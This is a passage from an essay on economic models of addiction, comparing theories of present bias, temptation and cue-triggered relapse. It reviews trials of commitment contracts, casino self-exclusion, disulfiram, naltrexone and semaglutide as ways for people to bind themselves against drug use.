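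The main evidence for the theory was that smokers seem to look ahead. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found that cigarette sales fell in American states where prices were going to rise the following year. But smokers could rarely have known about the rises, as Gruber and Köszegi pointed out in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001). Of 160 changes in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, legislators passed only eight a year or more in advance.

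Gruber and Köszegi therefore looked at the months between when a tax increase passed and when it took effect. Using birth records, which note how much each mother smoked, they found that smoking fell as soon as states announced an increase, even though cigarettes still cost the same. Mothers of newborns aren't typical smokers, and the estimate was only 2.3 times its standard error, but this is better evidence of foresight than the earlier studies had. However, a smoker can look ahead and still fail to follow her plans.

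### Present bias and the wish to be stopped

Gruber and Köszegi kept most of Becker and Murphy's model and replaced the constant discount rate. They used a formula from the economist David Laibson, in which a person values her life from period *t* onwards at

*U*ₜ + *β*(*δU*ₜ₊₁ + *δ*²*U*ₜ₊₂ + …).

In this formula *δ* is an ordinary discount factor, and *β*, a number between zero and one, is an extra discount on everything in the future. If *β* is 1/2 and *δ* is 1, the woman who must choose between 60 on Tuesday and 100 on Wednesday values them on Tuesday at 60 and 50, as she did under hyperbolic discounting. On Monday she values them at 30 and 50, so she plans to wait.

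Such a smoker sincerely plans to quit tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, she prefers to smoke. If she expects this, she would pay for a way to make smoking less attractive to her later self.

Gruber and Köszegi distinguish self-control devices, which make smoking worse, from quitting aids, which make it less unpleasant not to smoke. A consistent planner might well buy an aid, but only someone who distrusts her later choices has a reason to use a self-control device. Smokers regularly do so by betting with friends that they will quit or arranging to be embarrassed if they don't. In one study, participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit, which they gradually lowered.

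There is also evidence that smokers are naive about their future self-control. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 percent of them had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 percent of those who expected to quit were still smoking five years later, about the same as the 72 percent of those who expected to continue. Among adults, more than half of serious attempts to quit failed within a week, and the average smoker made a new attempt every eight and a half months. Gruber and Köszegi concede that a consistent planner might make repeated attempts to find out how hard quitting is, but they doubt anyone would take so long to learn.

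Their smoking data fit both models, because both predict that people smoke less when they expect higher prices. But the models imply very different cigarette taxes. In Becker and Murphy's model, the tax should cover only the harm that smokers do to others. In Gruber and Köszegi's, it should also cover the harm that each smoker does to her later selves. They estimated in 2001 that this harm justified at least another dollar a pack.

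Present bias explains why someone would break a resolution and wish for constraints, but it doesn't fit Charlie's experience. A present-biased person who relapses does what she most prefers at that moment. She may have dreaded the choice beforehand and may regret it afterwards, but she has no reason to think it a mistake while she is making it. Bernheim and Rangel note that addicts sometimes do think they are making a mistake, even as they make it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who has just broken a promise to her family has an obvious motive for describing herself as powerless.

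### Temptation as a cost

A person can want fewer options even if her preferences never change. In *Harmful Addiction* (2004), the economists Gul and Pesendorfer describe someone with a single, consistent set of preferences whose well-being depends on what she could have chosen as well as what she chose. For example, having a cigarette available can make her evening worse even if she never lights it.

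They give each option two values. Its commitment value, *u*, is what it would be worth if she had no alternative, and its temptation value, *v*, measures its pull when it is available. She chooses the option with the highest total, and her evening is then worth

max(*u* + *v*) − max(*v*).

The second term is the pull of the most tempting thing on offer, whether or not she takes it.

Suppose not smoking has a commitment value of 10 and no pull, while smoking has a commitment value of 6 and a pull of 3. The totals are 10 and 9, so she doesn't smoke, but resisting the pull lowers the evening's value by 3, to 7. Without cigarettes in the house, it would have been 10. She would therefore give up as much as 3 in value to have them removed, even though she was going to resist them anyway, which none of the other models predicts.

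In Gul and Pesendorfer's account, past use makes the pull stronger. Suppose it has doubled to 6 after a few months of heavy smoking. Smoking now totals 12, so she smokes, and the evening is worth 12 − 6 = 6. They call this compulsive consumption because it differs from what she would have chosen if she could have committed herself beforehand. They define a drug as addictive if using it makes a person more compulsive about it.

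This definition makes penalties look much less attractive. Suppose a tax lowers the commitment value of smoking from 6 to 3. Smoking now totals 9, so she stops, but the cigarettes are still available and her temptation to smoke is still 6. Her evening is worth 10 − 6 = 4, less than when she smoked. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a policy that only raises the price always makes the person in their model worse off, whereas one that only limits how much of the drug she can get makes her better off if she would have chosen none under commitment. A fine she imposed on herself would have the same drawback as the tax.

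They also model rehabilitation as a costly way to make the drug unavailable for one period. If it is cheap enough, the addict goes in and stays, and if it is too expensive, she never goes. In between, she uses more and more, checks in when her use has peaked, comes out and starts again. She binges just before she enters, because she knows that the clinic will soon weaken her addiction and so has less reason to hold back.

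A person who thinks this way can resist and still be right to want the temptation gone. But Gul and Pesendorfer's addict, like Gruber and Köszegi's, always does what she judges best at the time, all things considered. Bernheim and Rangel think these models leave out the main problem.

### When a cue takes over

Bernheim and Rangel assume that an addict's brain works in two modes. In the cold mode she considers all her options and their consequences, including how today's use will affect her later. In the hot mode she always takes the drug, whatever she would have preferred if she had thought about it. Cues such as the bar where she used to drink or a small taste of the drug put her into the hot mode, and this happens more often the more she has used in the past.

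In this account, the hot mode is a failure of attention. Nobody can consider every option, so the brain learns shortcuts. The smell of a barbecue makes a person think of food because she has eaten at barbecues before. The brain learns a bad shortcut from an addictive drug, so a familiar cue fixes her attention on the drug and the high and keeps the alternatives out of her mind. Her underlying preferences stay the same.

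Part of the evidence comes from the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have a small treat at any time or a better one if they waited for the experimenter to return. Covering the small treat made the children wait longer. Telling them not to think about it made waiting harder, because they kept checking whether they were thinking about it. Children under four had no preference about whether the treat was covered, but those over five had learned to precommit against a cue. They chose to have the treat covered and could roughly explain why.

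Vietnam veterans also fit the account. Those addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the war relapsed much less often than other young male addicts of the time. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that this was because the veterans encountered fewer reminders of the drug at home. Becker and Murphy would say that the veterans' lives had become less stressful, and both explanations are consistent with the figures.

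The hot mode also explains how a sincere resolution can fail. Suppose a woman never smokes in the cold mode but always does in the hot mode, and that on any given day a cue has a 3 percent chance of putting her into the hot mode. Even if her resolve in the cold mode never weakens, she has an 81 percent chance of getting through a week without smoking but only about a 6 percent chance of getting through ninety days. If each lapse makes her more sensitive to cues, her chances are worse after the first one.

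An addict who understands this has good reason to bind herself, but not every constraint will work. No fine, however large, can deter her in the hot mode, because she doesn't weigh consequences then. It can only encourage her to avoid the bar while she is still in the cold mode. Having no drug within reach does protect her in the hot mode. Bernheim and Rangel also mention disulfiram as a treatment that reduces relapse. That is hard to explain if, as they assume, an addict in the hot mode can't consider consequences, because the prospect of vomiting shouldn't deter her.

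The published version of their model, *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), assumes more modestly that an addict's drug use is "frequently a mistake". *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005) describes use as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake triggered by a cue. An observer may find it hard to tell whether smoking a particular cigarette was rational or a mistake.

Gul and Pesendorfer object that Bernheim and Rangel identify the person's real interests with her cold mode without saying why only that mode should count. Bernheim and Rangel answer that the hot mode involves no preference anyone could respect, since the person in it has failed to consider her options. That is reasonable if a cue works through attention. If it works by making her want the drug more, they would have to explain why the stronger desire doesn't count.

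Loewenstein's account allows for both effects. He groups craving with hunger, pain, anger and sleepiness as *visceral factors*, which feel good or bad in themselves and change how much a person wants other things. Their influence depends on their intensity. A slightly sleepy person sensibly goes home early, and a sleepier one puts her alarm clock across the room because she expects to want to stay in bed. At the extreme, people fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. People try to control themselves in the middle of this range, where they can foresee trouble and still act to prevent it.

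As a craving gets stronger, other aims lose their value. Cocaine users report that during a binge, food, sleep, money and the people they love all stop mattering. The craving also makes them short-sighted, but only about the drug. Loewenstein thinks that a hungry person will make a short-sighted choice between food now and more food later, but will probably choose between money now and money later as she would if she weren't hungry. A general discount rate can't explain this difference. Schelling's man who furiously scratches his hives may likewise be impatient only about the itch.

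Loewenstein's second claim is that people underestimate visceral factors they are not currently feeling. *Predicting Hunger*, by Read and van Leeuwen, supports this with an experiment in which people chose in advance between healthy and unhealthy snacks. Their hunger when choosing affected what they picked for a later occasion, although only their hunger on that occasion should have mattered. A smoker who makes her resolution after breakfast, with no craving, is therefore likely to prepare for a weaker craving than the one she will have.

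### What a cue does to a series of choices

The example of the woman who chooses each day between 60 now and 100 a day later shows how much difference a cue can make. When she treated Tuesday's choice as a precedent, waiting was worthwhile if the series had at least four choices.

Suppose that on Tuesday somebody lights a cigarette beside her, which raises the value of the smaller reward from 60 to 80. The later rewards stay as they were. To give her rule its best chance, assume she is certain that she will always wait in future if she waits today, and always give in if she doesn't. Over four days, giving in is worth 145 and waiting is worth 128.3. Over eight days, giving in is worth 183.1 and waiting is worth 182.9, so she still gives in. Waiting is worth more only when a ninth choice is included, by 192.9 to 189.7.

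The cue weakens her commitment even more if she is not certain that her later selves will wait. Waiting on Tuesday now means giving up 30 instead of 10, so to justify waiting, her example must raise the chance that they wait by three times as much as before.

| Choices in the series | Rise in the chance of later waiting needed, without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | No rise is enough |
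| 8 | 0.34 | No rise is enough |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Seeing a choice as one of a long series can still keep a person with an addiction from giving in, but only if she is quite confident that she will keep to the series. Someone who has relapsed several times may have enough confidence to resist on an ordinary day, but not when the craving is unusually strong.

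These figures assume that she expects to meet the cue only once. If she expected one like it every day, each smaller reward would be worth 80 on its day, and she would need a series of 78 choices before waiting was worthwhile. People who live among reminders of a drug are in roughly this position, which is a good reason for treatment programmes to advise them to move. If Read and van Leeuwen's result also applies to craving, her current craving may lead her to overestimate how often she will feel this way, and so to think she needs closer to 78 choices when nine would be enough.

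The cue can also make a sensibly chosen penalty too small. On Monday, a fine of 15 payable at once would have seemed more than enough, since without the cue any fine above 10 would make her wait. With the cue, taking the 80 and paying the fine still leaves her 65, more than the 50 she gets from waiting. She would have needed a fine above 30, or above 60 if it was not due until Wednesday.

The cue can work even on someone who isn't very impatient. Gruber and Köszegi cite evidence that *β* is usually above one half. At 0.7, with no other discounting, Wednesday's 100 is worth 70 on Tuesday. She would turn down the 60 without any rule or fine, but she would still take the 80.

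### Compulsion or choice

These calculations assume that a craving only makes the drug harder to resist. If Bernheim and Rangel are right about the hot mode, no penalty would be large enough to stop her, because she isn't weighing her options at all.

Doctors and psychologists have argued for decades over whether addicted people take drugs voluntarily or compulsively. In *Addiction Is a Brain Disease, and It Matters* (1997), Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, wrote that drug use begins as voluntary behaviour, but that prolonged use changes the brain as if a switch had been thrown. After that, he argued, the person seeks and takes the drug compulsively.

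The psychologist Gene Heyman argued against this view in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009). He cited national surveys in which most people who had ever been dependent on an illegal drug had stopped being dependent, usually without professional treatment. Many had stopped by their thirties, for ordinary reasons such as work, money and children. Heyman concluded that addicts choose as other people do, by comparing their immediate options, and that they get into trouble because they often prefer the drug each time they choose, even though a life full of drug use is worse.

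The neuroscientist Carl Hart tested this more directly, as he describes in his book *High Price* (2013). He recruited regular crack users who were not trying to quit to stay in a hospital ward. They smoked a sample dose without knowing its size, then chose several times between another dose of the same size and $5 in cash or vouchers. They often took the money, especially when the dose was small. Hart has reported that when he later offered $20, both crack and methamphetamine users took the money every time, though they would not receive it until they left weeks later.

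These choices are useful evidence because the participants had recently tasted the drug, and Bernheim and Rangel count a taste as one of the most powerful cues. If a taste reliably put people into a hot mode in which they always took more, $5 should have made no difference. But a hospital ward has none of the people and places that usually go with crack, and the participants knew they could get the drug again after the study. Hart showed that addicts can refuse a dose for money, but they may not be able to do so in every setting.

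Contingency management, a treatment that pays people for staying off drugs, tests the same thing in ordinary life and over a longer period. In *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* (1994), Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave 40 people the same counselling and offered half of them vouchers as well. For twelve weeks, the voucher group earned $2.50 for a first cocaine-free urine sample, and the payment rose by $1.25 with each consecutive one, with a bonus for every three. A positive sample earned nothing and reset the next payment to $2.50. A patient who never tested positive could earn just under $1,000. Those offered vouchers stayed off cocaine continuously for an average of 11.7 weeks, compared with 6 weeks for the others.

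The rising payments make a single lapse put more at risk, as a personal rule does, but they use money instead of the person's expectations about her own behavior. By her thirtieth clean sample, a patient was earning $38.75 per sample, so using cocaine once put much more at risk than that day's voucher. A personal rule would have required her to trust herself, but here the clinic kept count.

These results refute the idea that no incentive can affect what an addict does, but few defenders of the disease view now mean that by compulsion. In *Addiction as a brain disease revised* (2021), Markus Heilig and colleagues accepted some of the criticism, but held that behaviour which looks compulsive can exist alongside sensitivity to other rewards. They also argued that the ability to change depends on the brain, as addiction does, and that recovery without treatment doesn't count against a disease.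 They are right about recovery, since many illnesses pass untreated. But the more the disease view allows that addicts can stop for ordinary reasons, the less it helps us judge whether a particular relapse was a choice.

The vouchers don't settle this either, because a clean urine sample shows that the patient did not use cocaine, but not how she avoided it. She may have felt a craving and refused because $38.75 was at stake. Or she may have thought about the money on a calm morning and taken a different route home, so that no craving arose. Heyman's account requires the first explanation, while Bernheim and Rangel's model is compatible with the second. The smokers who cut down when a tax was coming don't settle the question either. Bernheim and Rangel accept that addicts respond to prices and plan ahead, and they place both abilities in the cold mode.

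Addicts probably do both, in proportions that vary with the drug, the person and the strength of the cue. Loewenstein's sleepy driver is a better analogy here than Leshner's switch. The driver stops being able to choose at some point between leaving work early and falling asleep at the wheel, but nobody can say exactly when.

### Commitments lost and commitments outbid

Whether a relapse counts against self-binding depends on which of these things happened. The theories also disagree about what would have prevented it.

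| Theory | What happens at a relapse | Does she want to be bound beforehand? | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and Murphy | She follows the best plan for her new circumstances | No | Better reasons to stop, or an easier way of stopping |
| Gruber and Köszegi | She prefers the drug because it is near | Yes, if she foresees it | A large enough penalty, or no access |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | Resisting would cost her more than giving in | Yes, even if she expects to resist | No access; a penalty may work but leave her worse off |
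| Bernheim and Rangel | A cue stops her from considering alternatives | Yes, if she understands this | Avoiding the cue, or no access |
| Loewenstein | Craving crowds out her other aims | Yes, but she underestimates the need | A stronger constraint than seemed necessary |

If addiction is compulsion, a relapse is a loss of agency, and it is misleading to say the person broke her commitment. Like the drugged father in Parfit's story, she becomes irrational, but a cue imposes her irrationality on her, and it makes her do what she was trying to prevent. Her relapse is then only weak evidence against resolute choice as a way of deciding, because a resolute chooser has to be able to choose when the time comes. She still needs some protection besides her resolution, since the cue may disable the ability she needs to keep it.

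If addiction is choice, the woman with the fine of 15 was still bound on Tuesday as she had arranged, but the drug's pull of 80 outweighed her commitment. Her failure would then count against relying on resolutions and fines of that size, but not against larger ones. She would also have to expect to need increasingly large commitments, because on Gul and Pesendorfer's account the drug's pull grows stronger each time she takes it.

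## What happens when people with addictions bind themselves

In theory, a fine above 30 would have stopped the woman whose craving raised the drug's pull to 80. Researchers have offered penalties, bans and medicines to real smokers, drinkers and gamblers. They measured how many people accepted, how many kept to the arrangement, and whether they did better than people who were not offered it.

### Money at stake

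In a commitment contract, a person agrees to forfeit money if she misses a goal she set herself. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested one for smoking on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Bank staff recruited 2,000 smokers in the street and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account with no interest and no withdrawals for six months. Smokers who then passed a urine test for nicotine would get their money back, and those who failed or missed the test would forfeit it to charity. Another 603 smokers received pocket-sized pictures of what smoking does to the body, and the remaining 616 served as a control group.

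Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, only 83 (11 percent) signed. A collector visited most of them to pick up deposits, and after six months the average account held about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income. Then 29 passed the test and 54 failed. On average, those who failed lost 277 pesos, while those who passed had deposited 1,080. Larger stakes may have made people try harder, or smokers who saw that they were failing may have stopped making deposits.

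A smoker could pass the six-month test after only a few days without cigarettes, so Giné and colleagues gave more weight to a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom roughly 9 to 15 percent passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people the bank couldn't test. Nearly everybody who was offered the pictures took them, but the pictures had no detectable effect.

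Signing the contract can hardly explain all of this improvement. An effect of 3.4 points among 781 people is about 27 extra non-smokers. But only 21 of the people who signed passed at twelve months (14 of the 29 who had passed before and 7 of the 54 who had failed), and some of them would surely have quit anyway. The rest of the difference must come from chance or from an effect of the offer on people who turned it down. Chance is plausible because the estimate is a little under twice its standard error, and Giné and colleagues mention the other possibility. They also disclose that two of them had ties to stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online.

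One woman who passed worked in a go-go bar, where customers and colleagues kept offering her cigarettes. She told the researchers she had refused them because she was afraid of losing her savings. That reason disappeared when the programme ended, and she relapsed soon after the one-year mark. When they interviewed her three years after the offer, she was smoking about 20 a day.

Few people want to risk their own money in this way. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Scott Halpern and colleagues, 2015) compared deposits with plain rewards among 2,538 employees of the American pharmacy company CVS Caremark and their relatives and friends. People in the reward programmes could earn about $800 by staying off cigarettes for six months. Those in the deposit programmes first paid in $150 of their own money, which they could win back, along with another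 $650, by doing the same.

Nine in ten people offered rewards for quitting smoking accepted them, but fewer than one in seven of those asked to make a deposit agreed. Among everyone assigned to each programme, including those who declined, 15.7 percent had stayed off cigarettes for six months with rewards and 10.2 percent with deposits, compared with 6 percent under usual care. By twelve months, roughly half of those who had quit in the incentive programmes were smoking again.

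| Programme | Accepted | Passed at six months, among those who accepted | Advantage of the offer over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine deposits | 11% | 35% | 3.4 to 5.7 points at twelve months |
| American deposits | 13.7% | 52.3% | 4.2 points at six months |
| American rewards | 90% | 17.1% | 9.7 points at six months |

The 52.3 percent quit rate partly reflects who was willing to pay a deposit, but the deposit itself also seems to have helped. Because Halpern and colleagues assigned the programmes at random, about one in seven people in the reward programmes would presumably have made a deposit if asked. They estimated that a deposit raised the quit rate among such people by 13.2 percentage points more than a reward did. If about a quarter of people had accepted deposits, and the additional depositors had quit as often as the existing ones, deposits would have matched rewards overall.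 But people who needed more persuading would probably have quit less often.

Halpern and colleagues later tried to keep the threat of loss without asking smokers to put up their own money. In *A Pragmatic Trial of E-Cigarettes, Incentives, and Drugs for Smoking Cessation* (2018), they automatically enrolled 6,006 smokers at 54 companies, all of whom could opt out. They gave each smoker in one group an account holding $600 and took money back when the smoker missed a target. Six months after their quit date, 2.9 percent of this group had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 2 percent of those who could earn $600 as a reward and 0.1 percent of those under usual care. The rates are low because most of these smokers had never asked for help.

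There is much more evidence for rewards than for deposits. *Vaping cessation interventions* cites a Cochrane review of 33 studies and about 21,600 participants, which found with high certainty that incentives improve long-term quit rates. The article also describes a 2024 trial by Kendzor and colleagues in which 320 smokers of low socioeconomic status did no better at 26 weeks when payments were added to counselling and medication.

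A reward can also be a commitment device if a person gives something up to have it. In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, for three weeks. Drivers on the sobriety incentive received 60 rupees for coming to the study office drunk and 120 for coming sober. Schilbach also let drivers choose between the incentive and a flat payment. In some of the choices, the flat payment was at least as much as a driver could earn by coming sober, so a driver who only wanted money would have taken it. Most drivers were willing to give up substantial sums to keep the incentive.

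The incentive covered only the part of the day that Schilbach could measure. Drivers randomly assigned to receive it drank less during the day, but their overall drinking didn't change, so they seem to have drunk more after the test. The incentive still helped them save 50 percent more, although they did not work or earn significantly more.

### Barred from the casino

Some gamblers ask a casino to refuse them entry, an arrangement called self-exclusion. This can stop them even when they no longer weigh consequences and a fine would not deter them. But it works only if the casino recognizes them and they have nowhere else to gamble.

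In *Analysis of a Casino's Self-Exclusion Program* (2000), Robert Ladouceur and colleagues questioned 220 people who were signing a self-exclusion agreement in Quebec. About a quarter had signed one before. Of these, 30 percent said they had stopped gambling completely during the earlier ban, but 36 percent had gone back into the casino, and half had gambled elsewhere.

Missouri had a stricter scheme, with a lifetime ban and possible arrest for gamblers who broke it. For *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (2010), Sarah Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people between four and ten years after they had enrolled. Most had gambled less since enrolling. Yet half of those who had tried to enter a Missouri casino had got in, so Nelson and colleagues suspected that enrolling had helped more than the enforcement. If so, much of the benefit came from making a public resolution.

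Online gambling makes customers easier to identify, but it also makes it easier for them to find another site. Sweden created a national register that lets people block themselves from every licensed operator at once, though unlicensed foreign sites don't check it. In *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (2020), Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff surveyed Swedish online gamblers and found that 38 percent of those who had used the register had gambled while excluded.

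These surveys have no control groups, and gamblers usually sign up after an especially bad spell, when many would have cut down anyway. In one of the few randomised trials, Julie Caillon and colleagues (2019) took 60 at-risk internet gamblers, excluded half of them from their gambling site for seven days, and found no short-term effect on their gambling. We can't learn much about a lifetime ban from a week's exclusion. The evidence on removing options is therefore weaker than the evidence on penalties, although in theory removal should hold in more circumstances.

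### A pill that punishes drinking

Doctors have prescribed disulfiram for alcohol dependence since the late 1940s. It interferes with how the liver breaks down alcohol, so drinking causes flushing, vomiting and a pounding heart. It is the closest real counterpart to the drug in Parfit's story, but it works more like the house buyer's bet, because the patient has to stay sane and respond to the threat of getting sick.

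She can also stop taking it. The drug's effect can last up to two weeks after the last dose, so a patient who wants to drink safely has to stop well in advance. This delay should protect someone whose only problem is that she overvalues immediate rewards. Suppose, as before, that giving in is worth 80 at the time and holding out is worth 100 a day later, with *k* at 1 per day. She prefers to give in only during the last three days before the chance to drink. A week ahead, giving in is worth 10 to her and holding out is worth 11.1, so she would keep taking the pill.

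Many patients stop taking disulfiram. In *Disulfiram Treatment of Alcoholism* (1986), Richard Fuller and colleagues followed 605 men at American veterans' hospitals for a year. One group received a normal daily dose of 250 milligrams. A second group received 1 milligram, too little to cause a reaction to alcohol, though the doctors told them they were taking disulfiram and warned them not to drink. The third group knowingly received only a vitamin. Only a fifth of the men took their pills reliably. Some may have disliked the side effects, and others may have wanted to drink even when they would have to wait a week to do it.

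Similar proportions of each group stayed completely abstinent, at 19 percent on the full dose, 23 percent on the tiny dose and 16 percent on the vitamin. But among the men who drank and completed all their interviews, those on the full dose drank on 49 days of the year, compared with 75 on the tiny dose and 87 on the vitamin. A man on the tiny dose could discover by having a drink that the threatened reaction wouldn't happen. That may be why the full dose reduced drinking among men who had already lapsed but didn't prevent the first lapse.

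The men who took their pills reliably were much more likely to be abstinent, even if the pill was a vitamin. A doctor who looked only at patients who kept taking disulfiram would therefore think it far more effective than it is.

Supervision makes it harder to stop taking disulfiram. In a British trial also called *Disulfiram treatment of alcoholism*, Jonathan Chick and colleagues (1992) asked 126 patients to name someone who would watch them take either disulfiram or vitamin C each day. Over six months, patients on disulfiram gained 100 abstinent days and those on the vitamin gained 69. The patients knew which they were taking, but the assessor didn't. Like Ulysses, the patients had given someone else a part in carrying out their plan, though they could still refuse the pill in front of that person.

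In *Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* (2014), Marilyn Skinner and colleagues combined 22 studies. In open trials, disulfiram outperformed the comparison treatment by an average of 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large benefit, but it showed no benefit in blinded trials. The benefit was also larger when somebody supervised the doses.

Failure in blinded trials is weaker evidence against disulfiram than it would be against most medicines, because patients in these trials have to be told that they may be taking it. The fear of a reaction can then deter a patient from drinking even if her pill is a placebo. If disulfiram works through that fear, blinding gives both groups the treatment. An open trial preserves the difference in fear between the groups, but it also lets hopeful patients and doctors exaggerate the results. Chick's trial used a blinded assessor, which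 reduced the exaggeration while preserving the difference in fear. This makes the trial especially useful, though the assessor still depended partly on what patients said.

If fear of a reaction explains these results, they count against the idea that a cue always stops people with addictions from thinking ahead, though most of the men in Fuller's trial drank anyway.

Surgeons have also implanted disulfiram under the skin so that patients can't skip a dose. In a blinded trial by Jon Johnsen and Jørg Mørland (1991), patients with real implants did no better than those with placebo implants. The implants probably release too little of the drug to make patients ill when they drink.

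### An injection that lasts a month

Naltrexone shows more clearly what happens when a patient can't change her mind from day to day. It blocks the brain's opioid receptors, so an ordinary dose of heroin has little or no effect. A person can take it as a daily pill or as an injection that lasts about a month.

In *Oral naltrexone maintenance treatment for opioid dependence* (2011), Silvia Minozzi and colleagues reviewed 13 trials with 1,158 participants and found that naltrexone pills generally did no better than a placebo or no medication. Only 28 percent of people stayed in treatment. Results were better in trials where somebody made patients take the pills, as was also true of disulfiram.

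Each injection lasts a month, so patients decide only once a month whether to take the drug. In *Extended-Release Naltrexone to Prevent Opioid Relapse in Criminal Justice Offenders* (2016), Joshua Lee and colleagues gave monthly injections to about half of 308 former offenders who had been dependent on opioids. The others received counselling and referrals for treatment. During the six months of injections, 43 percent of the naltrexone group relapsed, compared with 64 percent of the others. As with the woman in the go-go bar, the protection faded after the constraint ended. A year after the injections stopped, 46 percent of urine samples in each group were drug-free.

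Getting people to start the injection is harder, because they have to be free of opioids before the first dose, which would otherwise cause severe withdrawal. In a second trial, Lee and colleagues (2018) compared the naltrexone injection with buprenorphine, a milder opioid that patients take daily to reduce craving and withdrawal. Of 570 people, 72 percent of those assigned to naltrexone started it, compared with 94 percent of those assigned to buprenorphine. Over six months, 65 percent of the naltrexone group relapsed, compared with 57 percent of the buprenorphine group. Among people who started treatment, naltrexone, the stronger constraint, worked about as well as buprenorphine, with relapse rates of 52 and 56 percent.

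Naltrexone is less of a barrier to drinking, because it dulls only some of the pleasure and patients can still get drunk. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which patients given the long-acting injection had about 1.2 fewer heavy drinking days a month than those given a placebo.

### Weakening the craving itself

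Semaglutide is a GLP-1 receptor agonist, a drug that imitates a gut hormone and reduces appetite. Doctors prescribe it for diabetes and obesity, and some patients noticed that they had also lost interest in alcohol. If the drug works, it leaves patients with less desire to resist, without making alcohol unavailable or punishing them for drinking.

Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 people who were not trying to cut down. In a laboratory test, each participant could sit with a favourite drink and earn money by not drinking it for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as much as they liked. People on semaglutide drank substantially less than those on the placebo, though only 25 participants had complete data for this result. Those on semaglutide were no more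 likely to abstain and did not delay drinking any longer to earn money.

The same pattern appeared outside the laboratory over nine weeks. People taking semaglutide craved alcohol less and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on about as many days as the placebo group. Semaglutide therefore seems to have helped mainly after the first drink, when a personal rule against drinking has mostly stopped protecting a person.

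The largest trial so far, by Klausen and colleagues in Copenhagen, tested a higher dose of semaglutide for 26 weeks in 108 people with obesity who wanted treatment for their drinking. Everyone could have up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The share of days on which people drank heavily fell by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and 26 with the placebo. After adjustment for starting levels, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month. That is more than three times the figure for injected naltrexone, but the patients and methods differed too much for a fair comparison.

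| Trial | People | Length | Heavy drinking | Craving | How often people drank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendershot and colleagues | 48, not seeking treatment | 9 weeks | Fell more than with placebo | Fell more than with placebo | No clear difference |
| Klausen and colleagues | 108 with obesity, seeking treatment | 26 weeks | 13.7 points lower than with placebo | Fell more than with placebo | 10 points more abstinent days, just short of significance |
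| CU Anschutz (tablets) | 50, seeking treatment | 8 weeks | Fell more than with placebo | Lower day to day, but not in the laboratory | No reduction |

The last row is the most disputed. CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026), a university press release, announced fewer heavy drinking days and weaker daily cravings. Hedrih's *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (2026) apparently describes the same trial, but reports that the drug missed its main target and that participants drank as often as before. Klausen's group had also tested a related drug, exenatide, on 127 patients and found no overall effect on heavy drinking. According to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*, only 58 of them completed that trial.

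Participants in the Copenhagen trial could often guess whether they were getting semaglutide or a placebo. Nausea affected 57 percent of the semaglutide group and 7 percent of the placebo group, and most people on the drug lost a lot of weight. Fourteen people left the placebo group, five of them because they had obtained semaglutide elsewhere, while six left the semaglutide group. Knowing what one has taken is part of the treatment with disulfiram, but in this trial it makes the results harder to trust, because patients who hope the drug is working may report less drinking.

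Blood levels of phosphatidylethanol, a substance the body forms from alcohol, fell in the semaglutide group but didn't change in the placebo group, although the placebo patients also reported drinking far less. They had probably exaggerated their improvement, so the drug's real advantage could be larger than the self-reports suggest. But Klausen and colleagues collected no drinking data after week 26, so nobody knows whether the benefit outlasted the injections.

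If a drug of this kind reduces the desire to drink, it could also make ordinary commitments strong enough to work. The woman's fine of 15 was too small once a craving had raised the value of the smaller reward to 80, because waiting was worth only 50 to her. A drug that lowered that 80 to less than 65 would make the same fine sufficient, and one that lowered it to less than 50 would make the fine unnecessary.

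Gul and Pesendorfer's theory gives another reason to prefer this approach. A tax could make their heavy smoker stop, but it would leave her worse off. If a drug halved her temptation to smoke instead, she would stop and the value of her evening would rise from 6 to 7.

It is too early to recommend semaglutide for this purpose. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) reported in December that American regulators had not approved any GLP-1 drug for alcohol use disorder. It also described a survey in which nearly half of the people who drank when they started a GLP-1 drug said they had cut back within three months. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the drug was responsible, and its lead author called for large clinical trials.

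### Who signs, and who loses the stake

People who accept a commitment differ from those who refuse it. In the Philippines, 74 percent of smokers who signed the contract expected to quit within six months, compared with 48 percent of those who declined. Those who signed were also more likely to say they avoided places that made them want to smoke. Offering the contract at random makes the comparison with the control group fair, but it can't show what the contract would do for the 89 percent who didn't want it.

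The signers were also too optimistic, since only 35 percent of them passed and most lost their money without quitting. Giné and colleagues suggest that some may have knowingly risked the money to make a serious attempt, and several who failed said they had at least spent less on cigarettes.

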